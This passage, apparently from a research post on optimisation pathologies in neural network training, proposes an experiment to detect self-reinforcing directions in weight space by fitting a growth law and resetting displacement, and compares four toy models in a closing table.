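For one splotch, the growth law is dx/dt = g·x², where x is the distance from the place where the hills have no height. A network has no such marked place, so the fit needs a second unknown, a:

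push = g·(s + a)²,

where s is the distance that the researchers added. Suppose the fit puts the checkpoint 2 units from the zero point, and 400 steps later a copy is 3.3 units away. Exponential growth would bring it to about 5.6 units after 800 steps, but the Hills law predicts 10.

Even an accurate prediction would be ambiguous evidence that the toy model's mechanism operates in a deep network. Almost any smooth push is approximately parabolic over a short enough range, and escape from some saddles follows the same law as the runaway.

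Step 6 is meant to distinguish such an escape from a trap. The researchers would move the weights back to the average along the suspect direction, clear the optimiser's momentum in that direction, and continue training. In a comparison group, they would undo an equally long displacement in another direction with similar curvature. In a third group, they could hold the displacement at zero until the end, in case a single reset only restarts the loop. All groups need the same learning rate schedule and number of steps, and the researchers should compare them only after training ends. Wen and colleagues found that the order of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls, and the order of these groups could reverse too.

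It would be sensible to test this procedure first on two systems where the answer is known. In Tessellating Hills, removing all the sideways displacement after the ball has stopped puts it back on the smooth slope, where, at its usual speed, it would lower the loss by about 400 over the next 2,000 steps. In a deep linear network, the growth of the weights also reinforces itself, but removing that growth should delay learning and leave the loss higher. If the procedure couldn't distinguish these two cases, it would be no use on a language model.

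The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect that matters. To have a good chance of detecting a difference d in final loss, an experiment needs roughly 16·(σ/d)² runs per group, where σ is the standard deviation of final loss between runs. If σ is 0.005, detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 16 runs per group, and detecting 0.001 takes 400. Pairing runs that use the same batches could reduce these numbers, but only if the paired runs stay similar enough.

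### How to read the results

The strongest evidence in favour would be a direction that passes the check on fresh copies and follows the growth law beyond the fitted range. Removing the displacement in that direction should lower the final loss, and the runs that moved furthest in it should have finished with the highest loss. These results would show that the mechanism can operate in a network and how much it raises the final loss. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to repeat the search on ordinary runs picked at random.

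A push that weakened or reversed as displacement grew would count against the mechanism, because it would mean the landscape was pulling the weights back. It would also count against the mechanism if removing a self-reinforcing direction raised the final loss, because that direction would have been helping to reduce the loss. If removal made no difference, the loop might still exist, but any harm it did would be too small for the experiment to detect.

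A local minimum could also hold a run back without any feedback. Moving the run out of the minimum might then lower the loss, even though earlier displacement hadn't strengthened the push that brought it there. So the last step can't replace the earlier ones.

Finding nothing would leave several possibilities open:

- A loop that took hold before the checkpoint would affect all 40 copies, and subtracting their average would hide it.
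- Twenty copies can differ from their average in at most 19 independent directions, while a network has millions or billions. A weak loop could easily lie outside them.
- The pattern might change direction as the network learns, whereas the search assumes a fixed one.
- A loop could take longer to grow than the experiment lasts.
- Even if none of 40 independent runs contained a trap, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Copies from one checkpoint are less informative than that, because they share their early training.

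Branching at several points in training would help with the first problem. But Kwok and colleagues found that copies diverge after almost any change made at the very start, so many harmless directions might look suspicious there. Their results also varied between tasks, and for some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. A null result in one small image classifier would therefore be weak evidence about language models.

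### Four toys compared

None of the four toys in the table below passes every test. The edge of stability comes closest, although it isn't a search pathology. Its weakest point is that researchers still can't fully explain why sharpness rises. Another weakness is that Cohen and colleagues tested breaking the loop in a computed central flow instead of a real training run.

The entries for deep linear networks rely partly on the experiment with five parity skills. Nam and colleagues think that a model with ready-made, separate skills works in that experiment because the network learns the skills at very different times, so they hardly interfere with one another. A useful further test would be to make the skills about equally common. If they are right, the model's predictions should then get worse.

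For Adam's counterexample, the entry on breaking the loop refers to AMSGrad.

| Test | Tessellating Hills | Deep linear networks | Edge of stability | Adam's counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the assumption | Written in by hand | Multiplication of layers | Mostly known, except why sharpness rises | Real optimiser, contrived gradients |
| Measurable variables | Displacement, but not the hills | Strength of known skills | Sharpness | Gradients from each batch |
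| New numerical predictions | None yet | Timing of five skills | Sharpness, loss and path of the weights | Direction of trends, not their size |
| Breaking the loop | Untried | Shorter delays in small networks | Slower progress in a computed flow | Works in the toy, little gain elsewhere |
| Persistence with scale | Untested in networks | Mostly small networks | Rising sharpness at 7 billion parameters | Expected β₂ trend at 1.2 billion parameters |
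| Simpler explanations excluded | No, snagging remains possible | Partly, by comparison with one-layer models | Largely, in small networks | No, sampling noise also fits |
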